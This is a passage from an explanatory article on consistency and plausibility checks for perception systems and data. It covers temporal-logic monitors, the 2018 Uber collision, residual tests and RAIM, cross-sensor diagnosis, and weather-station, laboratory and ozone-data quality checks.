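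Longer intervals make constant errors in speed easier to find. Over half a second, the same 3 m/s error shifts the prediction by 1.5 metres. But brief errors are easier to find over short intervals, because the object has less time to actually change speed. An engineer could run the check over both a short and a long interval to catch both kinds.

No part of the motion check detects a constant position error. If the system always places an object two metres too far away, the object still appears to move smoothly and at a plausible speed. Buerkle and colleagues therefore pair the motion check with a comparison against lidar data.

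They tested both in a driving simulator, using a scene of pedestrians crossing a residential street and a scene of a busy junction. They inserted errors into the simulator's true list of objects and counted how many the checks caught. When position jumps were rare, the motion check caught over 95% of those larger than 0.4 metres. Its recall fell when they inserted jumps more often, because an error that affects nearly every report starts to look like a constant one.

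The speed tests inserted brief errors at a rate of 10%, and the check reliably caught those above 2 m/s, close to the 2.1 m/s that the formula predicts. It reliably caught constant errors only above 6 m/s. The paper reports precision and recall above 90% for position errors of more than 0.7 metres when the lidar comparison is included, and comparable performance for speed errors above the 2 and 6 m/s thresholds. But it also sets 3 m/s as the speed error that matters for safety, since this is roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. The check therefore does not reliably catch constant errors between 3 and 6 m/s, which are dangerous by the paper's own standard.

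The high precision also depends on how many errors the researchers inserted. In a separate test with noisy positions, the motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. If one report in a thousand is wrong and the check catches 90% of those errors, a false alarm rate of 0.5% gives a precision of only 15%. At that rate, a car that tracks 30 objects at ten updates per second would receive up to 1.5 false alarms every second. Engineers therefore often require a violation to persist before the car reacts.

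For about 30 objects, the check took an average of 5 milliseconds on a fast desktop processor and 13 on a low-power chip of a type suitable for safety-certified systems. New sensor data arrive every 50 to 100 milliseconds, so even the slower chip finished well before the next update, although the code was unoptimised Python.

### Writing the rules in a formal logic

All these checks are ordinary programs. Other researchers write their rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and test them with a general-purpose program. Temporal logics add operators such as "always", "eventually", "previous" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

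Standard versions of temporal logic describe a fixed set of signals, such as a car's speed and steering angle, but a video frame can contain any number of objects. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore adds the phrases "for every object in the frame" and "there is an object in the frame". Its rules can refer to an object's identifier, class and confidence. A "freeze" operator stores the current time so that a later part of the rule can measure how much time has passed.

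Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, give an example of a requirement that TQTL can express: the system must assign a class to every new object within one second, and the class must not change until the object disappears. A monitor tests this by recording when an identifier first occurs, looking for a class within the next second, and then comparing the class in each later frame with the one before. In the paper's short example driving clip, a detector breaks the rule by changing an object's class from cyclist to pedestrian in the third frame. An engineer who finds the rule too strict can relax it, for instance by requiring the right class in four out of five frames.

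TQTL has no way to describe regions of space, so it cannot express the rule that objects must not "teleport" between frames. Its successors, Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL) and Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), add operations on boxes, such as taking the overlap of two boxes and measuring its area. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, wrote two rules in STQL and tested them while a simulated car was driving:

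- If the detector is more than 80% confident of an object that is well away from the edges of the picture, the same object must have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 70%.
- An object's box must overlap its own box from the previous frame by at least 30% of its area.

Both constraints are soft. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car can break the first, because the detector may immediately assign high confidence to someone who was hidden a frame earlier. The second allows a box of constant size to shift sideways by up to 70% of its width between frames, so it is stricter for a pedestrian, whose box is narrow, than for a lorry at the same distance.

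The published formula for the second rule also contains a logical mistake. It requires the previous frame to contain *some* object for which the boxes overlap enough *if* it is the same object as the current one. Any other object meets this condition because the "if" part is false. So whenever the previous frame contains a second object, the rule cannot flag the first one, however far it has jumped. Changing "some object" to "every object" would fix this. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only computing time in their experiments, which would not reveal the mistake. A formal language makes a rule's meaning exact, but authors can still write a rule they didn't intend.

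Checking the rules was fast, but the time rose quickly with the number of objects, from about 0.02 milliseconds per frame with five objects to 0.6 milliseconds with ten. The most general formulas can require too much computation to be practical, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted part of STPL that a computer can check efficiently. Their tool works on recordings, and they used it to find inconsistent labels in public driving datasets.

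A few lines of Python work just as well for a simple rule such as flicker. However, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated rules about time are awkward to write with their tool and might need a specialised language. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that a carmaker could also give a supplier a list of formal requirements, and both could test the same perception system against them.

### Changing classes in the 2018 Uber collision

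On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's records, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her. The classification "other" means an unknown object.

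| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
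| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software had detected her in good time, but each time it reclassified her it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It treated her as either stationary or travelling along the lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

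The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed in this delay because of concerns about false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, and found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian in this way.

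Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite this collision as a reason for their rule on stable classes. In the records, the class was "other" one second after the first detection, 4.6 seconds before impact. If "other" does not count as a class, the rule would have fired then. Otherwise, it would have fired 4.2 seconds before impact, when the class changed to "vehicle". At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and was still about 74 metres from the point of collision. Within the software's own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

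A simple check could have raised an alarm early enough, but the alarm would only have shown that the classes were inconsistent, without identifying a pedestrian or predicting her path. For such violations, the tool by Kang and colleagues by default suggests the most common class in the group as the correction. That class could not have been "pedestrian" here, because the software never used it for her. To act on the alarm, the car would have had to slow down for an object it could not identify, and Uber had already chosen to delay braking because it expected false alarms.

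The check would also have needed an identifier that stayed the same when her class changed. When the lidar first detected her, the software treated her as a new object, although the radar had detected her 0.4 seconds earlier. If a program gives an object a new identifier whenever its class changes, a rule against changing classes will never detect a violation.

After the collision, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement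 came from keeping her earlier positions.

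## Checks between sensors

A second sensor can reveal a constant position error, which a check on one sensor's outputs over time would miss. Suppose a camera system places a car 40 metres ahead and a lidar places it 43 metres ahead. If normal measurement error cannot explain the gap, at least one of the two distances is wrong.

When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can help. If a camera and a radar both measure 40 metres, a lidar differs by three metres, and only one sensor has failed, it must be the lidar, because removing either of the others would leave two that disagree. If more than one sensor could have failed, the same readings could also mean that the camera and the radar are both three metres off.

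### The residual test

Engineers extend this comparison to any number of measurements with a linear model:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* is a list of *m* measurements, *x* is a list of *n* unknown quantities, and *e* is the list of measurement errors. The matrix *H* converts any possible state of the world into the measurements that perfect sensors would make of it. We know *z* and *H*, but not *x* or *e*. The method of least squares estimates *x* by finding the state that fits the measurements most closely:

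*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*.

The residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the measurements and the values this estimate predicts. Noise keeps it from being exactly zero even when every sensor works, so the test needs a threshold. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, and each measurement is scaled so that its noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the squared residuals follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom when nothing has failed. The engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and looks up the matching threshold.

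Suppose three sensors mounted side by side measure the distance to the same car as 40.1, 39.9 and 43.0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. There is one unknown, so *H* is a column of three ones and the least-squares estimate is the average, 41.0 metres. The residuals are −0.9, −1.1 and 2.0 metres. Dividing each by 0.5, squaring and adding gives 24.1. With 3 − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, this sum exceeds 13.8 only once in a thousand tests when the sensors are working, so the check flags the readings.

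To find the faulty sensor, the engineer can repeat the test, leaving out one reading at a time. The sum is 19.2 without the first reading, 16.8 without the second and 0.08 without the third. The threshold for one degree of freedom is 10.8, so the remaining two readings are consistent only when the third is left out.

A single wrong reading also pulls the estimate towards itself, which hides part of the error. In this example, a 2.2-metre error in one sensor has only about an even chance of triggering the alarm, even though it is more than four times the normal noise.

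### Errors that leave no residual

Some errors do not affect the residual at all, whatever their size. Substituting the estimate into the definition of the residual gives

*r* = (*I* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ)*e*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Now suppose the errors have the form *e* = *Hc* for some *c*. Then

*r* = *Hc* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Hc* = *Hc* − *Hc* = 0,

while the estimate is wrong by exactly *c*. The reason is that *z* = *Hx* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*), which is what perfect sensors would measure if the true state were *x* + *c*. A more sophisticated test of the same measurements would not help, because they are identical to correct measurements of a different situation.

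For the three sensors mounted side by side, *Hc* means adding the same amount to every reading. Suppose a technician enters the wrong mounting position and all three distances come out three metres too long. A car 40 metres away might produce readings of 43.1, 42.9 and 43.0 metres. The sum of squares is 0.08, far below the threshold. This is a common-mode error, and a fourth sensor on the same mount would have it too. Someone who tampers with several sensors could also cause errors that agree, so passing the check is only weak evidence that there was no sabotage.

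The placement of sensors also affects which errors can be detected. Suppose two sensors stand at opposite ends of a 100-metre stretch of road and measure their distances to a car between them. The distances must add up to 100 metres. If both sensors read three metres too long, the sum is 106, which is impossible. But if one reads three metres too long and the other three metres too short, the sum is still 100, and the car appears three metres from its true position. Engineers who know which errors sensors are likely to share can therefore arrange the sensors so that those errors cause a contradiction.

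### Satellite navigation

The established use of the residual test is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard way to detect faults when aircraft navigate by satellite. The receiver measures its distance to several satellites and solves for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. The clock error adds the same amount to every distance, so it is a common-mode error. But because RAIM solves for it, an equal error in all the distances affects only the clock estimate and leaves the position correct.

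Measurements from four satellites always fit the four unknowns, so there is no residual to test. A fifth satellite makes it possible to detect a fault. Identifying the faulty one requires a sixth satellite, because removing any one of five leaves four measurements that fit perfectly.

The test can miss a fault, so RAIM also calculates a protection level, which is a limit on the position error that holds with a specified probability even then. If the protection level is larger than the error the aircraft can tolerate, the system counts as unavailable and the crew must rely on other instruments. Bruvik and colleagues note that the protection level would be infinite if every combination of errors were possible, since an error of the form *Hc* can be any size. RAIM obtains a finite limit by considering a fixed list of possible faults and their probabilities, so the guarantee depends on that list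 as well as on the measurements.

Bruvik and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a neural network that helps an aircraft land by locating points on the runway in a camera image. The runway's four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation make six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If other instruments supply the orientation, there are three unknowns and five degrees of freedom. The test can reveal one misplaced corner, but all four corners come from one network and one image, so their errors may be related. If the network shifted all four corners to where they would appear from further left, the residual would be zero and the test would miss the error.

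Other researchers have adapted the test to different conditions. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) predicts each satellite measurement from the others and tests the differences one by one, without assuming normally distributed noise. It divides the permitted false alarm rate among the tests to keep false alarms rare overall. *Towards Reliable UAV-Enabled Positioning in Mountainous Environments* (2020) applies the ordinary residual test to *N* distances measured by a drone. The test has *N* − 3 degrees of freedom because three coordinates are unknown.

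### Finding missed cars with two views

The residual test works on numbers, but an object detector produces a list of boxes, and a missed car has no box. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) searched for missed cars by comparing the boxes in similar images. Their stereo check uses two cameras mounted side by side. They estimate how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images and use this to transfer the right camera's boxes to the left image. If a transferred box matches no detection there, the detector may have missed a car. Their temporal check uses a tracker to follow each car from frame to frame by its appearance. If the tracker places a car where the detector finds nothing, they also count this as a possible miss.

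A disagreement can have causes other than a missed car. The tracker may have drifted, something may hide the car from one camera, or the detector may have invented a car in one of the images. The researchers therefore trained a filter to separate real misses from false alarms. It uses 11 features of each disagreement, including the position and size of the box and how far other boxes overlap it, plus the length of the track for the temporal check. The training data came from a video game, where the correct labels are known, and one of the tests used KITTI, a set of real driving videos.

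The table shows results on KITTI for three detectors, ordered from least to most accurate. The measure is average precision, which averages a check's precision over different levels of recall. For a program that flags every disagreement, average precision is in effect the share of disagreements that are real misses.

| Detector | Temporal, flag everything | Temporal, after filter | Stereo, flag everything | Stereo, after filter |
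|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

With the best detector, flagging every temporal disagreement was already right 87% of the time, and the filter raised the score to 0.94. The earlier point that a check's precision falls as the model improves holds only if the false alarm rate stays the same. A better detector probably also invents fewer cars, which removes one cause of false alarms.

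The two checks mostly found different errors. For RRC on KITTI, the temporal check identified 1,335 misses and the stereo check 1,509, but only 493 were in both sets. Adding the recovered cars to RRC's output raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84.0% to 87.5%. Ramanagopal and colleagues also ran the temporal check on unlabelled video from Oxford and found several intersections with about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. A company could map these error rates to decide where to test its cars.

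If the detector misses a car in both stereo images, its outputs agree and the stereo check passes. The temporal check also passes if the detector has not yet found the car in any frame. The average precision covers only disagreements, so it excludes these cars. With a score of 0.94, the check could still have found far fewer than 94% of missed cars, since both cameras supply nearly identical images to the same detector.

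### When a camera and a lidar miss the same object

A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, so they may miss different objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same driving scenes and comparing both with the correct labels for 187,544 objects. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%.

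Comparing the detectors can reveal a miss only if one of them found the object. At least one detector missed the object in 62.2% of cases, and both missed it in half of those. The next table divides the results by distance. Its last column shows the share of objects both would have missed if their errors were independent, which is the product of their separate miss rates.

| Distance | Both found it | Only one found it | Neither found it | Neither, if errors were independent |
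|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Comparing the two detectors' outputs could reveal 82% of the objects that at least one of them missed within 10 metres, but only 28% beyond 50 metres. At every distance, the detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their errors were independent, presumably because small or partly hidden objects are difficult for both. Both detectors missed the same 46% of bicycles, 37% of pedestrians and 23% of cars.

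These figures depend on the detectors. Cao and colleagues found that a stronger detector for either sensor reduced the share of objects that both missed. They also counted an object as missed if a detector placed it too inaccurately, so some of the missed objects would still have appeared in the output. Because they did not count detections of objects that were not there, the results do not show how many disagreements would be false alarms.

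Processing each sensor's data with a different method may further reduce shared errors. Rahman and colleagues describe a check on a neural network that marks the road in camera images. A program locates the edges of the road from the geometry of nearby lidar points and compares them with the network's result. Poor training images could mislead the network but would not affect the geometric calculation.

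### Diagnostic graphs

A self-driving car may have a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own detector, and a fusion program that combines their results. One fault can make several comparisons between these modules' outputs fail at once. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, use a diagnostic graph to work out which module is responsible. Each node of the graph is a module, and an arrow from one module to another means the first tests the second by comparing their outputs. The model comes from 1960s research on computers with many processors. It assumes that a working module's tests are always correct, while a faulty module's tests can give any result.

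A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than κ modules have failed. For a graph with *N* modules, this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

1. κ is at most (*N* − 1)/2, so working modules are in the majority.
2. At least κ other modules test each module.
3. For each whole number *p* from 0 to κ − 1, every group of *N* − 2κ + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

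With two sensors, the first condition limits κ to one half, so the tests cannot identify even one fault. With three, κ can be 1. The other conditions then require that each sensor tests at least one other and is tested by at least one other. It is enough to arrange the tests in a ring, where the camera tests the lidar, the lidar tests the radar, and the radar tests the camera. If the lidar fails, the camera's test of the lidar fails and the radar's test of the camera passes. The faulty lidar's own test may give either result, but no other single fault produces this combination.

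Antonante and colleagues' object detection system has four modules, so it can identify at most one fault at a time. They also compared outputs across two successive moments, which gives a graph with eight nodes and lets the system identify two faults. However, a module that fails at both moments counts as two faults, so the larger graph still guarantees identification of only one lasting failure.

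They tested the system in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. The scene copied a 2020 accident in Taiwan, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of 20 runs, and the car crashed each time. The monitor raised critical alarms an average of about four seconds before impact, and the paper concludes that the monitor would have prevented nearly all the accidents.

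The paper reports that 92% to 100% of critical alarms were correct, depending on the weather, light and traffic. It describes the correct and false alarms as shares of test cases, but the two figures add up to 100% in every scenario, so they are probably shares of the alarms and measure precision, not recall. Most of the false critical alarms occurred in rain, when Apollo mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. Less serious false alarms were much more common, at 68% in traffic.

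A second experiment inserted false satellite positions for a few tenths of a second. The monitor detected every fault, but it identified the faulty modules only 46% of the time when it used tests across two moments, and never without those tests. The false positions also corrupted the car's combined position estimate, so two modules were wrong, and the graph guarantees correct identification only when one module is faulty.

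### Tests that sometimes fail

The guarantees also assume that tests are reliable. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) relax this assumption in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. Their larger graph for Apollo can identify up to five faults if a test always fails when anything it covers is wrong. It can identify up to three if a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, as when two classifiers make the same mistake, and none if a test may pass whenever there is any fault. They describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build in practice.

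Their test for missed objects, for example, only counts the objects in the area both sensors cover. If the camera misses one car and the lidar misses another, the counts are equal and the test passes. A separate position test may still fail, but it would report the wrong type of fault.

The 2022 paper therefore adds a probabilistic method that learns from labelled examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then finds the most likely set of faults given all the results. In simulation, this method identified faults with a precision of 85% and a recall of 67%. A much simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm.

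In another simulation, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so the tests passed and the alarm stopped. The alarm returned when the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could keep a record of the deer and use it to predict that the deer was probably still there.

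### Roadside sensors

Fixed sensors beside a road can also send data to passing cars. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, combined comparisons between such sensors with simpler checks on each reported object. The checks test whether the object is:

- within the sensor's field of view and not hidden behind another object that the sensor has reported;
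- on or near a road, according to a digital map;
- within physical limits, such as a length of 25 metres and a speed of 80 metres per second.

Another rule treats an object as implausible if its length and width are both under two metres but it moves faster than 20 metres per second. This is a soft constraint, since a partly hidden car can look that small. The method combines the results into a probability that the object exists. It also records a miss when a sensor has a clear view of the area where other sensors have reported an object but fails to report it.

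This method looks for a lasting fault in a sensor, while most of the checks described so far look for individual wrong outputs. It averages results over five-second intervals and looks for a statistically clear change from a period without faults. It assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time.

In the first simulation, 12 radars stood 50 metres apart along a motorway, and the researchers turned one a few degrees out of position. Vehicles then seemed to drift off the road, their estimated probability of existence dropped near that radar, and its share of misses rose. In the second simulation, the researchers made the same radar accept weak signals as vehicles too readily, so it reported vehicles that did not exist. The neighbouring radars then recorded more misses because they did not detect these vehicles. A high share of misses can therefore point to a fault in a different sensor.

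The third simulation placed two lidars at a city intersection and gave one a blind spot, as if mud had splashed on its cover. The blocked lidar's share of misses rose, and Geissler and colleagues conclude that the method can identify the faulty lidar even with only two sensors. Their own results suggest it cannot, because the same lidar would also have recorded more misses, and the probability of existence would also have dropped, if the other lidar had reported vehicles that weren't there. The two faults might differ in where the misses occur, but the share of misses cannot distinguish them.

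The three simulations show that the faults leave measurable traces. The paper does not report precision or recall, so it is unclear how often the method would find such faults on a real road.

### Recent monitors for cars

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues built a monitor for a one-eighth-scale model car (*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, 2024). It compares the objects detected by a camera system and a lidar system, including their class, size and distance. To avoid alarms about irrelevant objects, it considers only an area around the car that changes with the car's speed and steering.

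The researchers staged three scenes with a stationary car. The monitor fired when only one system detected a wooden pedestrian inside the area. It did not fire when the pedestrian was outside the area, or when both systems detected a traffic light inside it. These were the intended results, but three scenes are too few to establish an error rate. By design, the monitor also does not fire when both lists are empty, so it cannot detect a pedestrian whom both systems miss. This is a particular concern because both systems use the same type of neural network. The paper describes only one source of distance measurements, the lidar camera, so an error there could affect both lists.

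After an alarm, the car still has to decide which measurement to use. *RACF* (2026) compares an object's distance from a depth camera with its distance from a lidar, and gradually switches to a corrected distance as the two diverge. The correction has a weight of

*w* = ((*d* − *τ*₁) / (*τ*₂ − *τ*₁))^*γ*,

where *d* is the size of the disagreement, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the lower and upper thresholds, and *γ* controls how quickly the weight rises. The fraction in brackets stays between 0 and 1. With thresholds of one and three metres and *γ* = 1, for example, a disagreement of two metres gives the correction half the weight. The lidar distance only triggers the correction and does not replace the camera's, because the researchers found the relationship between the two measurements too unstable. But with only two sensors, a faulty lidar could also trigger a correction when the camera was right.

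These comparisons cannot reveal an object that every sensor misses. *TRIM* (2026) instead monitors a lidar detector's internal neural network activity, which can be unusual even when the output contains no contradiction.

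## Anomaly detection and the difference between unusual and impossible

TRIM has learned from past data which internal activity in a detector tends to accompany missed objects. It does not test whether the detector's output breaks a rule. Many other monitors also learn their limits from data. An anomaly detector, for example, learns what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from them. An impossibility check instead uses a limit derived from physics or logic.

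If the highest temperature a weather station has ever recorded is 38 °C, a reading of 41 °C would be unusual but could be correct. A maximum of 20 °C and a minimum of 25 °C on the same day would be impossible, although both are ordinary temperatures. A detector that had learned only the normal range of each number would flag the 41 °C reading but miss the impossible pair.

A learned limit requires plenty of past data, most of it correct, but nobody has to understand the system. It can therefore reveal faults that no engineer thought of. A derived limit needs no past data, so it works from the first day, but someone has to know the constraint and what the numbers mean.

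Learned and derived limits also fail differently when conditions change. A learned limit flags correct data that are new. Retraining on recent data solves this, but the detector may then also accept readings from a sensor that is slowly drifting out of calibration. The derived limit that a day's minimum cannot exceed its maximum stays valid however the climate changes, though it can still give false alarms if people start recording a different quantity under the same name.

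### Weather stations

The US National Climatic Data Center runs 19 automatic tests on more than 1.5 billion daily records of temperature, rain and snow. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes these tests, which use both learned and derived limits.

A range test flags any temperature below −89.4 °C or above 57.7 °C, and any daily rainfall below zero or above 1,828.8 millimetres. Negative rainfall is impossible, but the other limits are world records, which a real storm or heatwave could break. This rarely matters, because most flagged values are far outside the records and come from mistakes such as wrong units.

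Another test calculates a separate range for each station and time of year, and flags any temperature more than six standard deviations from the average. At Thule in Greenland, the average minimum for 12 June was −1.2 °C with a standard deviation of 2.43 °C, so the test flagged a reading of −19.4 °C in 1975.

The step test flags a temperature at least 25 °C warmer or colder than both the day before and the day after. One of the neighbour tests compares each station with the three to seven nearest stations within 75 kilometres. It first subtracts each station's usual temperature for that time of year, then flags a reading that differs by at least 10 °C from all the neighbours' readings on that day, the day before and the day after.

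Other tests look for contradictions. Clay City, Illinois, recorded a maximum of −1.7 °C for 28 February 1985 and a minimum of 3.9 °C for the next day. Both days include the moment when one day's record ended and the next began, so these values cannot both be right. A third reading, taken at the end of the first day, agreed with the maximum but conflicted with the minimum, so the program flagged only the minimum.

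To measure precision, the researchers examined samples of flagged values by hand, using scans of the observers' original forms where they could.

| Group of tests | Share of observations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| World records and repeated values | 0.021% | 97% |
| Outliers for the station | 0.006% | 88% |
| Contradictions and steps | 0.207% | about 100% |
| Comparison with neighbours | 0.009% | 91% |
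| Whole station record | 0.0001% | about 100% |
| All tests | 0.243% | 99% |

Durre and colleagues call the share of flags that are wrong a "false-positive rate", but this is 1 minus precision. The false alarm rate is far lower, at roughly one in 40,000. The outlier and neighbour tests set only 6% of the flags but probably caused most of the false alarms. The paper's text gives the precision of these tests as 90% and 87%, slightly different from its table.

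Real but extreme weather is the usual cause of false outlier alarms. Rainfall and snowfall are especially difficult to test because most days are dry and a few are very wet. The researchers gave up on an outlier test for snowfall because every threshold they tried produced too many false alarms, particularly in places where snow is rare but can be heavy. Neighbour tests can fail in mountains, or when a weather front has reached one station but not the next. A front can also cause a real temperature step. The paper reports some false alarms from the step test and does not give that test's precision separately, but the designers required every test to have a precision of at least 80%.

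A contradiction test can also fail when the data don't mean what its designer assumed. One test flags snowfall if the temperature stayed at or above 7 °C for three days. In some countries, observers recorded summer hail in the snowfall column, so the test flags entries that were correct by local convention. The researchers accepted this because the files don't distinguish hail from snow, and at least as many of the summer entries are mistakes as are hail.

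Recall is much less certain. The researchers examined 125 values that had passed every test and judged two snow depths wrong and one temperature doubtful, which they summarise as 99% valid. If 1% of all unflagged observations were wrong, about 15 million errors would remain, compared with 3.6 million flagged values, and recall would be about 19%. The sample is too small to establish this, but the calculation shows that checks with 99% precision can still miss most errors.

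### Swapped blood samples and impossible journeys

Clinical laboratories use a form of step test called a delta check, which compares a patient's result with the same patient's previous result. A large difference may mean that someone has swapped two samples or mislabeled a tube. If there was no such mistake, the cause is usually a real change in the patient, for example after bleeding, a transfusion or dialysis. Laboratories can reduce these false alarms by choosing measurements that normally change slowly, such as the average size of red blood cells.

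Swaps are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one sample in 2,000 comes from the wrong patient, and a delta check catches half of these swaps and flags 1% of correct samples. Out of 200,000 samples, the check would produce 50 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones, a precision of 2.4%.

Blood groups give a nearly hard constraint, because a person's group almost never changes except after a bone marrow transplant. A changed group is therefore strong evidence of a mix-up. But the check would miss swaps between patients with the same group. If 45% of patients are group O, 40% A, 11% B and 4% AB, two random patients share a group 38% of the time.

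Impossible-travel alerts apply a physical limit to account logins. If someone logs in from London and then from New York an hour later, they would have had to travel about 5,600 kilometres in that hour. No passenger aircraft flies that fast, so the second login triggers an alert that an intruder may be using the account.

There is a firm limit on how fast a person can travel, but the software only estimates the person's location from the internet address of the connection. False alerts usually come from virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, sometimes in another country. Mobile networks and errors in the location database can also cause them. Precision therefore depends heavily on how many users have a VPN. The alert also misses any intruder who connects from near the real user.

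Security software can reduce false alarms by learning which locations and VPNs each organisation normally uses. Its alerts then depend partly on what it has learned, so an intruder who uses one of the familiar VPNs may not trigger them.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

The best-known story about an anomaly detector rejecting correct data concerns the ozone hole, the severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) recounts the version circulating among statisticians. NASA's software supposedly suppressed the low readings from its satellite, and NASA found them only after British and Japanese scientists published their own measurements. When Pukelsheim asked NASA about this, Richard McPeters, who led its ozone processing team, contradicted most of the story.

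The satellite, Nimbus-7, measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back by the atmosphere. The software converted these measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. The software could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged anything below 180 units as a possible error but did not delete it.

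Data processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not get to the October 1983 readings until mid-1984, when they noticed a sudden increase in flags over Antarctica. They suspected a fault in the instrument, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled this out. They also compared the readings with the only ground measurements they had, from the South Pole. The station there reported a normal value of about 300 units, while the satellite readings were below 180.

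The ground station later withdrew its measurements, which were wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths. The British station at Halley Bay had correct low values but did not send its data to the international archive. Jonathan Shanklin, one of its scientists, had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and nobody had yet processed the relevant data.

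New measurements from the South Pole confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. In December, NASA's team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but the British scientists published first, in May 1985. Satellite measurements later showed that the depletion covered a large region around the South Pole each spring, according to a history of the discovery by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency.

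The popular version is therefore right that the software marked real readings as suspect and that the British published first, but wrong that the software discarded the readings or that NASA noticed them only after the British paper. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin (2017) blames poor communication between research groups more than overconfidence in algorithms. This account relies heavily on NASA scientists' recollections. In an interview that a reader quotes below the article, Joseph Farman, who led the British work, complained that nobody had been looking at the flagged data. But he also said that NASA knew about the low values before his paper appeared, and the conference summary supports this.

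The 180-unit threshold came from past experience. McPeters called it reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. Logic alone rules out only negative amounts of ozone. A check for negative values would not have flagged the ozone hole, but it would also have missed most instrument faults.

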